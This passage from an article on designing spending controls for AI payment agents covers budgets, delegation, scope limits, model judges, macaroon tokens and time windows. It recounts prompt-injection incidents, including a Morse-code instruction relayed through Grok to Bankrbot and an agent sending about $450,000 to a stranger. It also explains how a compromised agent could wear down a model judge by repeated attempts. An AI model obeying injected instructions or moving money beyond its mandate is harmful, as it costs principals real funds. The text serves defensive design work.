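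Khan's own remedy is a library for the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same value twice. The library makes each budget such a value, so a programmer who tries to give one budget to two sub-agents gets an error before the program runs. The library enforces the ceiling no better than a correct lock does, but a programmer can't forget to use it. For a single agent making one call at a time, it prevents overspending no better than a simple counter. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, because there were no simultaneous requests.

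Many existing tools check spending too late or count steps instead of money. Khan gave five common arrangements a two-cent ceiling and a task that made the agent keep retrying, and all five exceeded the ceiling in every run. Three limited the number of steps, which doesn't limit what each step costs. The other two counted money, but only after each call had returned, so they let through the call that broke the ceiling. One extra model call may cost a fraction of a cent, but if the agent is buying plane tickets, one extra transaction could cost another $1,640.

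### Costs that nobody knows in advance

Nobody knows before a model call how long the answer will be, so the program must reserve an estimated amount. A high estimate protects the ceiling but ties up money. Khan's default method reserves roughly four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median was 2.5, because a minority of calls with very large reservations pulled the average up.

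Over-reservation does the most harm near the end of a budget, when it blocks calls that the remaining money could cover. Khan connected the library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a five-cent ceiling. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library refused the other 18. Calls averaged about 0.18 cents, but the library reserved about a cent for each, so the agent stopped with enough money left for five more. Over-reservation also limits parallel work, because a five-cent budget allows only five calls at once if each reserves a cent, although it could cover 27 at their average cost.

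If the program asks the model's provider to count the tokens before each call, the amount it reserves falls to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but each call takes one or two seconds longer. That delay is trivial for an agent booking a hotel but serious for one that makes thousands of small calls.

Low estimates are worse, because they let spending pass the ceiling. Syed and Silaghi show that the overshoot can't exceed the sum of the underestimates. If an agent reserves $10 for each of eight jobs and every job costs $12, spending can pass the ceiling by at most $16. This bound is useful only if the underestimates have a limit. Khan warns that they have none for some reasoning models, because providers charge for the hidden text these models produce before they answer, and the usual cap on answer length doesn't cover it.

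Even for an ordinary purchase, the final charge may differ from the price shown at checkout, because a card payment has two stages. First, the card's issuer authorises the payment, which means it confirms that the money is available and holds it. Later, the merchant captures the payment by submitting the final amount, which in some trades is higher than the amount authorised. An American restaurant gets authorisation for the bill, then captures the bill plus the tip. A petrol station may get authorisation for a token sum such as $1 before the driver fills up. Hotels and car-hire firms can add charges after the customer leaves, and the exchange rate on a foreign purchase may change between the two stages.

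A ceiling that counts only authorisations misses amounts the merchant adds later. Suppose an agent with a $100 ceiling pays a $90 restaurant bill, and the restaurant captures $108 with a 20 per cent tip. The $90 authorisation passes the check, but the principal pays $8 more than the ceiling allows. The program should reserve the largest amount the merchant could capture, and add the payment to S only when the final figure arrives. Moving the money to a prepaid account doesn't entirely solve the problem, because some issuers let a late charge push the balance below zero and then ask the customer for the difference.

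### Dividing a budget without copying it

An agent may hand parts of its task to sub-agents, for example one to book a flight and another to book a hotel. It can safely give each of them a copy of its scope limit, but not of its budget. If the agent may buy only travel, two sub-agents with the same restriction can also buy only travel. But if it has $500 and allows each sub-agent to spend $500, they can spend $1,000 in total.

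Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in the preprint *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that this problem persists in systems that enforce attenuation, the rule that an agent cannot pass on wider authority than its own. Their example is AIP, a protocol whose signed tokens carry a dollar ceiling but no running balance. Two $500 tokens each satisfy the rule because neither exceeds the parent's limit, but together they permit $1,000 of spending unless other software adds up the spending.

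One solution is to subtract a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget when the parent hands over work. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a preprint about a Python library for controlling agents, describes this approach. A parent with $500 that gives a sub-agent $200 keeps $300. Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 that gave a sub-agent −$50 would have ended up with $150. The next version fixed the error. The library also has no information about model prices, so the application that uses it has to report each dollar cost, and unreported costs don't count against the budget.

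The alternative is to leave the money in one pool and charge every expense at several levels. The runtime for long-lived agents in Zhang's preprint *Agent libOS* (2026) applies each charge to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it, and an action has to fit within all of their limits. It uses this method for resources such as model calls, data and processor time, and Zhang warns that its counts of model calls don't represent money. The arithmetic would be the same for dollars: if a sub-agent spent $80, the recorded spending of the sub-agent, its parent and its grandparent would each rise by $80.

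Splitting a budget and pooling it suit different tasks. If a parent agent splits $500 equally between two sub-agents, neither can buy a $400 ticket, even when the other has spent nothing. A pool lets either of them buy it, but each must be able to reach the shared record before every payment. Zhu and Wang prove that a pool can't avoid this requirement. When two agents have lost contact, neither can tell whether the other has spent the last shared dollar, so neither can safely spend it until they reconnect, unless it was assigned to one of them in advance.

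The parent agent's own spending also has to count toward its budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses the rule that a parent's direct costs plus all its sub-agents' budgets must not exceed the parent's budget. If every agent follows this rule when it delegates, total spending can't exceed the original amount, however many layers there are. For example, a parent with $2,000 that has spent $150 on a train ticket can give its sub-agents at most $1,850.

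Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, suggest that a parent agent set aside 10 to 15 per cent of its budget for unexpected costs and divide the rest among its sub-agents in one of three ways. It can give them equal shares, set each share in proportion to the expected difficulty of the job, or let them request amounts up to a cap. With a $2,000 budget and a 10 per cent reserve, three equal shares come to $600 each. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused money goes back to a common pool, so if one spends only $450, the pool grows from the $200 reserve to $350.

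Returning money to a pool is safe only when the payment's outcome is certain. Zhu and Wang describe a parent that has permission for two payments and divides it between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The parent decides that A has crashed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment completes. The workers have now made three payments on a permission for two, although the shares added up correctly at every stage.

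The mistake was to treat silence as proof that A's payment had failed. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, an uncertain payment counts at its maximum possible cost until the payment service proves what happened. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on closing the books after agents make payments, gives the example of a $200 hotel payment that times out. Pausing the agent doesn't help, because the payment may already be waiting at the provider. The preprint distinguishes reserving enough money for every charge that could still arrive from knowing which charges occurred. A budget ceiling requires only the reserve, so the program can stay within it while the outcome of the hotel payment is unknown.

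This caution can keep money locked up for no reason. If the Tokyo agent's $1,700 payment times out, it has $300 left and can't book another flight until someone finds out what happened. If the program released the reservation too early, the agent might buy a second ticket and leave the principal with a bill for $3,400. Some systems, including Syed and Silaghi's Pollard, let reservations expire so that a crashed program can't hold them forever. Pollard's guarantee therefore excludes any work that finishes after its reservation has expired. That may be acceptable for computing time, but when a payment could still go through, a person should call the airline or the bank to check.

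These designs for uncertain payments have strong proofs but little practical testing. Nandi and colleagues ran their service through 864 generated sequences of events and found no errors, but the payment provider was a simulation they had programmed to report outcomes truthfully. Zhu and Wang also tested without a real payment service. Both proofs apply only if every payment goes through the system that keeps the record.

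### What the ceiling should measure

The reservation rule works for any quantity that software can add up, so a principal has to decide which quantity to limit. Limiting cash outlay, the money that leaves the account, works for a plane ticket but fails for deals that create a debt without an immediate payment of the same size.

Suppose an agent subscribes to a service at $15 a month with a one-year minimum. The first payment passes a $20 per-transaction ceiling, but the principal now owes $180. If the mandate also has a $100 total ceiling on cash, the program allows six payments and refuses the seventh. The refusal doesn't save any money, because the principal still owes the remaining $90 under the contract.

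Short selling is more dangerous. A trader who shorts a share borrows it, sells it, and has to buy it back later to return it to the lender. Shorting 100 shares at $20 brings in $2,000. If the price falls to $15, the trader buys them back for $1,500 and keeps $500, ignoring fees. If the price rises to $80, buying them back costs $8,000, for a loss of $6,000. If a program that tracks cash credited the $2,000 from the sale to the budget, the trading agent's $10,000 would become $12,000 just as the agent took on the risk.

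Three other measures are available. Notional value is the number of shares multiplied by their price, which is $2,000 here. Exposure is the amount the principal would lose in a stated bad case, such as a 50 per cent move in the price. Maximum liability is the most the principal could ever have to pay. The table compares them, assuming the buyer pays for the shares in full and ignoring fees.

| | Buying 100 shares at $20 | Shorting 100 shares at $20 | Subscription at $15 a month, one-year minimum |
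|---|---|---|---|
| Cash outlay on the first day | $2,000 | None, though the broker requires collateral | $15 |
| Notional value | $2,000 | $2,000 | $180 |
| Exposure, if the price moves 50 per cent the wrong way or the service goes unused | $1,000 | $1,000 | $180 |
| Maximum liability | $2,000 | No limit | $180, or more if it renews |

Notional value is easy to calculate, but it treats buying and shorting as equally risky, which they aren't. If the program adds up the notional value of every order, the ceiling can also prevent an agent from closing a position. A trading agent with a $10,000 ceiling could buy $10,000 of shares and then be unable to sell them, because the sale would count as another order. To avoid this, the program has to measure the positions the agent currently holds instead of the orders it has placed.

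Exposure takes direction into account, but the amount depends on the bad case someone has chosen. The short seller loses $1,000 if the price rises 50 per cent, from $20 to $30, and $6,000 if it rises to $80. An agent can try to limit the larger loss with a stop order, an instruction to buy the shares back if the price reaches, say, $30. But if a takeover offer overnight moves the price from $25 straight to $80, no one will sell at $30, and the order goes through at around $80.

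A principal can know for certain how much they could lose only by measuring maximum liability. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a preprint on enforceable agreements for agents, comes close to this measure in its example of a family trip. The agent's €2,000 budget limits "commitments, including fees" rather than cash already paid, so a €900 hotel room counts in full as soon as the agent books it. Before every booking, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the total will stay within €2,000, and a separate program checks the proof before allowing the booking. The limit holds only if the booking service never charges more than the stated amount, which the proof assumes but can't enforce.

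An agent can also commit money from a digital wallet by granting another program an allowance, which lets that program withdraw up to a stated sum later. No money moves when the agent signs, and *AESP* notes that freezing the agent afterwards doesn't cancel the allowance. A ceiling on liability would include the full allowance from the moment of signing.

Counting commitments in full blocks some sensible behaviour. An AI travel agent might want to hold two refundable €1,200 rooms while a family decides between them. Under a €2,000 ceiling on commitments, it can hold only one. A ceiling on cash would allow both if the hotels charge on arrival, but the family would face a €2,400 bill if the agent failed to cancel one. For most principals, the protection is worth the lost flexibility, and one who disagrees can raise the ceiling for that booking.

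For trading, maximum liability has to cover the agent's whole portfolio. Suppose the agent that shorted 100 shares at $20 also buys a call option, which gives it the right to buy those shares at $30 until a certain date. Until then, it can lose at most $1,000 on the shares, plus the price of the option. Selling the option would bring in cash but make the maximum loss unlimited again, and a program that checked only purchases would allow the sale. The program therefore has to recalculate the maximum before every order, including sales, and again when the option is about to expire. A principal who doesn't want to build such a program can forbid short selling, borrowing and derivatives. The agent can then lose no more than it paid for its shares, so a simple ceiling on cash is enough.

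## Scope limits

Suppose a company approves the renewal of a software licence with a named supplier and lets its purchasing agent pay by card. The agent finds a cheaper quote and buys from another seller instead. The payment goes through because it is within the card's limit, but nobody approved that seller. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) uses this kind of case to distinguish a card's spending limit from purchasing authority. A budget ceiling high enough for the approved purchase can't block a cheaper one, so the mandate also has to limit what the agent does with the money.

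### The dimensions of scope

A scope limit can restrict a payment along seven dimensions. The table gives a possible setting of each for the agent booking a flight to Tokyo.

| Dimension | What it restricts | Possible setting for the Tokyo agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do, such as pay once, subscribe, add a payee or request a refund | One-time payments |
| Payee | Who may receive the money | Four named airlines |
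| Goods or merchant category | What the money buys, or what kind of business sells it | Air tickets |
| Payment instrument | The means of payment | A virtual card |
| Asset | The currency, token or security that the agent may pay, buy or sell | US dollars |
| Account | Which account the money leaves, and where refunds go | The prepaid account |
| Purpose | The goal that the payment must serve | This principal's trip to Tokyo |

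A payment is in scope only if it satisfies every restriction, and any dimension the principal leaves out is unrestricted. If the Tokyo mandate lists four airlines and nothing else, the agent could sign the principal up for an airline's paid membership, which renews every year. It could also pay for the ticket by bank transfer, which is harder to reverse than a card payment. A trading agent's scope has the same dimensions, but the list of permitted assets matters far more.

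Commercial cards for agents can already restrict payments in several ways. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a guide from a company in this market, describes checks on the merchant's category and region alongside limits on the amount and number of payments. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes a card that adds limits by currency. *Payment Mandate*, part of the specification for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), has fields for permitted payees and payment instruments. But card networks give each merchant a category code based on its main line of business, so a category limit doesn't restrict what an agent buys from a permitted merchant.

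### Exact and interpreted checks

A check is exact if it compares recorded values under a fixed rule, so that any correct program gives the same answer to the same request. For example, checking whether a payee is on a list is exact, but checking whether a purchase serves the trip requires interpretation, because the answer depends on facts and preferences that the mandate doesn't record, and sensible people could disagree.

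Checks with exact rules can stop some very large mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a preprint, describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that received a request from a stranger for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. A $500 limit or a list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer, and neither check requires knowing what the agent was trying to do.

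The comparison is reliable only if the data on both sides is reliable. A principal approves a merchant's name and a sum in dollars, but a blockchain payment instead contains a destination address, the address of a token contract (the program that keeps that token's accounts), and a whole number of the token's smallest units. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a preprint on agents' crypto wallets, proposes that the wallet use trusted registries to translate the principal's terms into these values, and store the result for the agent's session. If the wallet instead accepted whatever address the checkout page supplied, an attacker who controlled the page could set both the payment's destination and the address it is checked against. Checking the token's name is also unsafe, because anyone can create a token and call it USDC.

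Programmers also make mistakes when writing exact checks. In *Bounded Loops*, a preprint on verifying agents' work, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report finding 47 checks in their own automated tasks that passed when the thing they should examine was missing. The code had already shipped and passed review. A payment rule with the same flaw might refuse any shopping basket with an item labelled "gift card" but accept a basket with no labels at all. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways, the same checks wrongly accepted 23.3 per cent of it.

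### Hard cases under the Tokyo mandate

FluxA's standard example compares two $400 charges, one from an airline and one for a software subscription. Posting as fluxapay, the company says its system can tell them apart without a vendor list by understanding what the user wants. That is true of this example, but a rule that allows only merchants in the airline category would also handle both charges correctly, without having to understand what the user wants.

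A rule that allows any airline purchase would admit a $400 charge for a ticket to the wrong city or for somebody else's seat. The principal can express part of the purpose as exact rules by requiring the right passenger name, arrival airport and travel dates. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that many requirements that seem to need judgement can be reduced to exact rules, though some of the reductions are crude. One replaces "the prose is readable" with an average of at most 25 words per sentence. The flight rules work only if the airline supplies the booking details in a form the program can read.

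An unrequested subscription is less clearly out of scope when the software is related to the agent's task. In FluxA's *Securing AI Agent Payments With Intent-Based Spending Controls*, the agent books a flight but also subscribes to a travel tool it found while searching. A model could reasonably conclude that a fare tracker serves the trip, but the principal asked for one flight and probably doesn't want a monthly bill. Restricting the agent to one-time payments blocks the subscription without anyone having to decide whether the tool is useful.

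A marketplace is difficult for a different reason. Suppose the principal lets the agent buy a suitcase from a marketplace that also sells gift cards. The marketplace is on the payee list, and an ordinary card authorisation gives the issuer the merchant and total but not the items. If the agent buys a $100 gift card, anyone who learns the code can spend the money on whatever the marketplace sells. The ceiling still limits the loss, but the scope limit no longer applies to that $100.

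To exclude gift cards, the enforcement point needs the contents of the basket. In AP2 the merchant signs the contents of the checkout, as *ActWithin* (2026) explains, so software can compare the items with the mandate before paying. But the merchant chooses how to describe the items, so a fixed rule against "gift cards" would miss a "digital present code". A model would probably recognise that as a gift card. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a preprint about merchants' websites, points out that the signature doesn't show that the basket matched what the person asked for.

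The last case is a payment to an unlisted travel insurer. An exact payee list and a limit to the airline category would both block it. But if an airline sells the same policy at its own checkout and takes the payment itself, the charge appears under the airline's name and passes both checks. A model could judge the policy itself, but it would have to guess whether this principal wants insurance. FluxA's *A Sentence Is Not a Wallet* includes travel insurance among the points that the Tokyo request leaves open. The sensible response here is to escalate, since the principal has not made a decision that analysis could recover, and can make one in seconds.

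### Deriving scope from a request

Few principals will fill in seven dimensions for every task, so software has to derive most of them from the request. This creates a risk that someone other than the principal will supply them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes another incident, in which an attacker sent the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, a digital membership token that raised Grok's permissions. The attacker then got Grok to decode a message in Morse code and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

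Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, address this problem with a system called IntentCap. The system, which they describe in a short preprint, divides the agent's inputs into four sources and lets each fill only certain fields of a permission:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
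- Workflow instructions, such as a company policy or a manual, supply the permitted procedure.
- Tool descriptions supply the format of each call and the credentials it may use.
- The running environment, which includes web pages, files and tool results, supplies observed values.

The permission is a "lease", a short-lived grant for one operation with its own arguments, budget and expiry. IntentCap produces and uses it in four steps:

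1. A labeller marks each input according to where it came from. If the origin is unclear, as with a document that the user has pasted into a message, the prototype doesn't let the text fill any field that grants authority.
2. An issuer works out the most that the user has authorised, using structured parts of the request such as selected files and named destinations.
3. A language model proposes a lease. It may choose fewer destinations or a smaller budget than the user authorised, but never more.
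4. A deterministic checker, which contains no language model, confirms that each field comes from the source that owns it and that the lease doesn't exceed the user's authority. Only then does the action go ahead, and the checker uses up the lease in the same operation.

In Zheng and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the results in a named software repository. One PDF contains hidden instructions to use an attacker's repository instead. Even if the model follows them and proposes a lease for that repository, the checker refuses because no passage in the user's request names it. The PDF may still supply the report's contents.

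A payee plays the same role as the repository. If a hotel page tells the Tokyo agent to pay a "verification deposit" to a named account, the account number comes from the environment, which is not an authorised source for payment destinations. But the request doesn't name an airline either, so a strict checker would also block payment to the real airline. Zheng and colleagues allow values from other sources where the user has authorised a way of selecting them, so the principal could approve a list of airlines and let the agent pick one, though somebody would still have to supply the list.

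Some legitimate requests let a document determine the payee. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a preprint on a rival defence, gives the example "Read bills.txt and pay the electricity bill it describes." The amount, €156.90, and the account number both come from the file. Strict field ownership would block the payment unless the user could designate the file as a source of payees. In the worked example, Agent-Sentry instead checks whether the file contains orders or addresses the AI, whether the payment matches the bill, and whether the user asked for a payment based on that file. The payment passes these checks and goes ahead. A well-made forged bill would pass them too, but comparing the account number with the electricity company's known one would catch it.

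Zheng and colleagues tested IntentCap by replaying recorded events from four public benchmarks, including the two that Suresh and Gao used for AgentCap. It accepted nothing unsafe across 3,746 security-sensitive events. In a test of harmless behaviour, it covered all 3,813 reference actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks. The researchers also compared 24 leases with scopes assigned by hand, and all matched.

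To find out whether the division into sources mattered, Zheng and colleagues merged all four into one trusted source. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 per cent. When they merged just two sources at a time, it accepted 43 to 50 per cent of these events, depending on the pair. The checker therefore relied mainly on the separation to refuse them. However, a replay tests only whether the checker handles recorded events correctly. The team has yet to measure how often attacks succeed against a live agent, how much delay the checks add, or what happens when an attacker targets the labeller or the model that proposes leases.

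### The dispute over judging purpose with a model

FluxA argues that fixed rules can't anticipate legitimate spending. A rule such as "only pay approved vendors" requires someone to choose the vendors in advance, but which payments make sense depends on what the agent is doing. A trip may involve a seat fee, a visa, an airport train and a night in a hotel after a missed connection. A short list of vendors would block most of these payments, and a list long enough to cover them all would also allow many purchases unrelated to the trip.

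The company checks each payment in up to three layers, each needing more computation than the last. The first applies rules that catch banned categories, obvious departures from the mandate and repeated identical payments. Next, software compares the payment with the stated objective, using an identifier that ties each transaction to its mandate. If the result is unclear, a second model decides based on the original request, the agent's past actions and the current payment. The agent has to justify every payment, and after a refusal it receives an explanation so that it can try something better.

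FluxA's own figures support its complaint about rules. Its paper, *The Last Door Before Money Moves*, reports on a program that checks the fields visible in a mandate and a payment request, such as the amount, currency and host. On a benchmark of 1,020 cases, the program never refused a payment that it should have approved, but it accepted 72.4 per cent of those it should have refused. Its overall accuracy was 61 per cent, which implies roughly 400 wrong acceptances. Checking only visible fields misses many payments that should be refused, at least in cases like these, but these figures don't show that a model would catch them.

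*RAILS* (2026), a preprint that proposes a clearing system for agents' work, tested nine language models as judges on a related task. The models had to decide whether to clear work when the evidence was the agent's own report. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never cleared a defective report, but they cleared only 41.7 to 50 per cent of the legitimate work. Every model that cleared more than 70 per cent of the legitimate work also cleared between 43.3 and 96.7 per cent of the defective reports. The percentages are rough because the test had only 48 scenarios, and the preprint is promoting an alternative to model judges. Still, none of the nine was both safe and useful, and a model judging the purpose of a payment faces a similar choice between blocking good payments and admitting bad ones.

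An attacker can also try to persuade the judge. In FluxA's design, the judge reads the agent's history, and a compromised agent writes the justification for its own payment. The judge's explanations are meant to help an honest agent correct mistakes, but a compromised agent can use them to revise its next attempt. It may also succeed just by repeating the request. If a judge wrongly approves a certain payment one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the agent has a 65 per cent chance of getting it through within ten attempts.

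FluxA limits the model's role in MandateFence, a program described in *A Sentence Is Not a Wallet* that turns a request into a mandate. A model may propose the mandate's fields, but deterministic validators decide whether the user's words or a trusted policy support them. FluxA reports that MandateFence was 73.2 per cent accurate on a benchmark of 370 cases, while a program that refused everything would have scored 71.4 per cent. MandateFence never refused a valid request, but it accepted 37.5 per cent of the requests it should have refused.

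### Requiring two approvals

A principal can use a model to screen payments without trusting it, by requiring every payment to pass both an exact check and the model. The model can then block payments that the exact check would allow, but it can't let through any that the exact check rejects.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the same result in terms of error rates. Adding a judge can't raise the share of bad requests that get through or lower the share of good requests that the system refuses. The proof doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so it holds even if an attacker completely controls the judge.

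Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment requests, 900 good and 100 bad. The exact check approves all the good ones and 30 of the bad, while the model approves 855 of the good ones and 40 of the bad. If both must approve, 855 good payments go through and at most 30 bad ones, depending on how many of the same bad requests both approve. Even if an attacker persuades the model to approve everything, the exact check still limits the result to 900 good payments and 30 bad ones, the same as with no model. But if either approval is enough, at least 40 bad payments go through, and an attacker who controls the model can get all 100 accepted.

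Companies already apply a similar rule to people. PYMNTS reports that 57 per cent of chief financial officers in one survey required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. With two approvers, neither can send the money alone, but both can still make the same mistake, whether they are two employees or a model and an exact check.

Requiring two approvals only partly addresses FluxA's objection that exact rules block payments they should allow. The unlisted travel insurer stays blocked even if the model gives good reasons to pay it. The principal could widen the exact check to admit any seller of travel or insurance and rely on the model to narrow the choice. The exact check would then guarantee only that the seller is in the wider set, so a manipulated model could let the agent pay any seller in it. For occasional purchases, it is safer to keep the list short and send blocked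 payments to a person. An agent that pays dozens of new suppliers a day would overwhelm that person, so its principal may have to accept the wider set with a low ceiling.

The guarantee is also lost if a model writes the exact check. In an example from FluxA's developer guide, *X402 Payment*, the agent drafts a mandate to spend up to ten cents on trading recommendations over 30 days, and the user reviews and signs it. The draft includes a description in ordinary language, a category and a list of permitted hosts (sellers' web addresses), but the list is empty. In another FluxA example, the list contains one host, and the software looks for a suitable mandate by host, amount and currency. A host list lets the exact check compare the payee with the sellers the principal approved. If an agent can leave the list blank and the principal signs without noticing, the check's approval is very little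 evidence about the payee.

### Passing on a narrower scope

An agent that delegates part of a task should narrow the scope it passes on, but OAuth, the most common framework for granting one program access to another, makes this awkward. Only the server that issues a token can narrow it (*AIP*, 2026), so the agent must either go back to that server or pass on its own token unchanged.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. A macaroon is a list of restrictions, called caveats, followed by a signature. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

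Suppose a payment service holds a secret key, K. It creates a grant with a random identifier and computes a starting signature, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). It then adds a restriction and uses s₀ as the key for the next signature. Whoever receives the grant can narrow it by the same method, using the signature they hold as the key. Three agents working on the Tokyo trip might hold these grants:

| Holder | Restriction added (r) | Signature the holder receives |
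|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | r₁: payee is airline A, airline B or hotel H; expires on Friday at 6 p.m. | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁) |
| Flight agent | r₂: payee is airline A or airline B; at most $1,700 per payment | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂) |
| Checkout agent | r₃: payee is airline A; at most $1,640 per payment; expires in ten minutes | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, r₃) |

To pay airline A $1,640, the checkout agent presents the identifier, all three restrictions and s₃. The payment service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and confirms that it ends in s₃. It then checks the payment against every restriction. A payment to hotel H would satisfy r₁ but fail r₂ and r₃. If the checkout agent deleted r₃, it would need s₂ to match the shorter list, which it can't recover from s₃. It could add a fourth restriction, "payee is hotel H", but the grant would then permit no payments, because no payee can be both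 the airline and the hotel.

Every restriction on a grant must hold, so adding one can't widen the grant, and the service never has to decide whether one grant is narrower than another. AgentCap instead compares each new token's limits with those of the token above it. It treats a request for wider authority as malformed, and checks that every link in the chain has a valid signature and hasn't been revoked.

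Macaroons take so little computation that one can be issued for a single payment. In the 2014 tests, one HMAC calculation took 2.8 microseconds, against 458 for an RSA signature, a standard kind of public-key signature. However, only a service that knows K can verify the chain, and anyone who knows K can forge a wider grant. *AIP* accepts macaroons for simple delegation inside one trusted system, and notes that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a macaroon-based token for AI agents. *CAPMAS* (2026), a preprint on delegation between agents, points to Biscuit, a similar token that uses public-key signatures, for cases where separate organisations must check the same grant.

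A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who copies the checkout agent's grant can use it until it expires. The $1,640 restriction limits only individual transactions, so the service must also track total spending.

Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation was the third-party caveat, a restriction that requires proof from another service. Whoever adds the caveat creates a new key and encrypts one copy for the payment service and another, along with the condition to check, for the outside service. If the condition holds, the outside service uses the key to sign a proof, which may be valid for only seconds. The payment service decrypts its own copy to verify the proof. The company renewing its software licence could require proof from its procurement department's system that the supplier is approved. The cheaper seller would not be approved, so the payment would fail even though the card had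 plenty of money on it.

A principal could also make the judgement of purpose a third-party caveat, with a model as the outside service. That would implement the two-approvals rule, because a fooled model could supply its proof but couldn't remove the list of payees. Without such a service, the words "for the trip to Tokyo" are of little use as a restriction. An agent can add them to a macaroon, and the signature stops anyone from deleting them, but the payment service can't check whether a $400 charge is for the trip.

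## Time windows

In the Tokyo example, the travel agent's grant expires on Friday at 6 p.m., but expiry is only one of four things that the phrase "time window" can cover:

- The expiry of a mandate is the moment after which it authorises no new payments.
- An execution window is the set of dates or hours in which a payment may take place, such as weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.
- A counting period is the time over which software adds up spending for a repeating limit, such as $100 a day.
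- A task deadline is the time by which the principal needs the result.

AP2's payment mandates have separate fields for expiry, execution dates and recurrence. They have no field for a deadline, which is an instruction to the agent rather than a limit on its authority.

Confusing a mandate's expiry with the deadline for a useful purchase can waste money even when every check works. Suppose the principal needs a ticket by noon on Wednesday to apply for a visa, but the mandate expires on Friday. The agent could then buy a ticket on Thursday, too late for the application. If the mandate expired on Tuesday instead, the agent would lose the last day on which a purchase could help. A mandate can also be valid while no payment is allowed, for example if the principal signs it on Monday but permits payments only from Thursday, when their salary arrives. Each of these times needs a time zone, because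 6 p.m. on Friday in New York is already Saturday morning in Tokyo.

### Fixed, rolling and refilled allowances

A repeating limit of "$100 a day" can follow three rules. One is the fixed window, in which the program resets its running total at midnight, so an agent can spend $200 in the two minutes around the reset. Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*, a guide to limiting requests to web services, calls this a well-known problem but notes that fixed windows remain common because they are simple and need little memory.

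Under a rolling window, the program adds up the payments from the previous 24 hours before it allows a new one. The agent can never spend more than $100 in any 24-hour period, even one that spans midnight. The program has to store the time and amount of every recent payment, whereas a fixed window needs only one total.

A refilled allowance holds at most b dollars. Each payment reduces the balance, which refills at a steady rate r until it reaches b again. Network engineers call this a token bucket, and the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* defines it by the same two numbers. An agent can spend at most b + rt over a time t, because the balance starts at no more than b, gains at most rt, and can't go below zero. *RFC 2211* (Wroclawski, 1997), a technical standard for internet traffic, applies the same bound to the amount of data a sender may transmit.

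The table applies each rule to the same four requests. The agent has spent nothing beforehand, the tank starts full, and the agent doesn't retry a refused payment.

| Request | Fixed: $100 per calendar day | Rolling: $100 in any 24 hours | Refilled: capacity $100, refilling at $100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:59 p.m., $100 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Tuesday 12:01 a.m., $100 | Approved | Refused | Refused ($0.14 available) |
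| Tuesday noon, $50 | Refused | Refused | Approved ($50.07 available) |
| Wednesday 12:01 a.m., $100 | Approved | Approved | Refused ($50.14 available) |
| Total spent | $300 | $200 | $150 |

The fixed window allows $300 in just over 24 hours because that period overlaps three calendar days. The rolling window allows the last payment only because the first was made 24 hours and two minutes earlier.

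The refilled allowance has the lowest total here, but it isn't always the strictest. An agent could spend the full balance and then each dollar as it arrived, for a total of $200 in 24 hours. To guarantee at most $100 in any 24 hours, the principal would have to make the capacity and one day's refill add up to $100, for instance $50 each. The agent could then never make a $100 purchase, and its long-run spending would fall to $50 a day. A refilled allowance therefore suits a steady stream of small charges better than occasional large ones.

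### Time limits in wallets and bank payments

Crypto wallets already offer allowances of this kind, including one on Base, a blockchain developed by the exchange Coinbase. Base's *Spend Permissions* explains that the owner of an account names a spender, a token, an amount, the length of a period in seconds, and start and end times. A program on the blockchain records how much the spender has taken in the current period and starts again from zero in the next. This makes it a fixed window, although Coinbase describes some of these settings as "rolling windows". If the period is one day, the spender can still take two days' allowance by withdrawing just before and just after the reset.

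According to Base, the permission is valid from its exact start time up to, but not including, its end time. The function `isValid` checks whether the owner has approved the permission and not revoked it, but ignores the time. It therefore returns "true" for an expired permission that was approved and never revoked.

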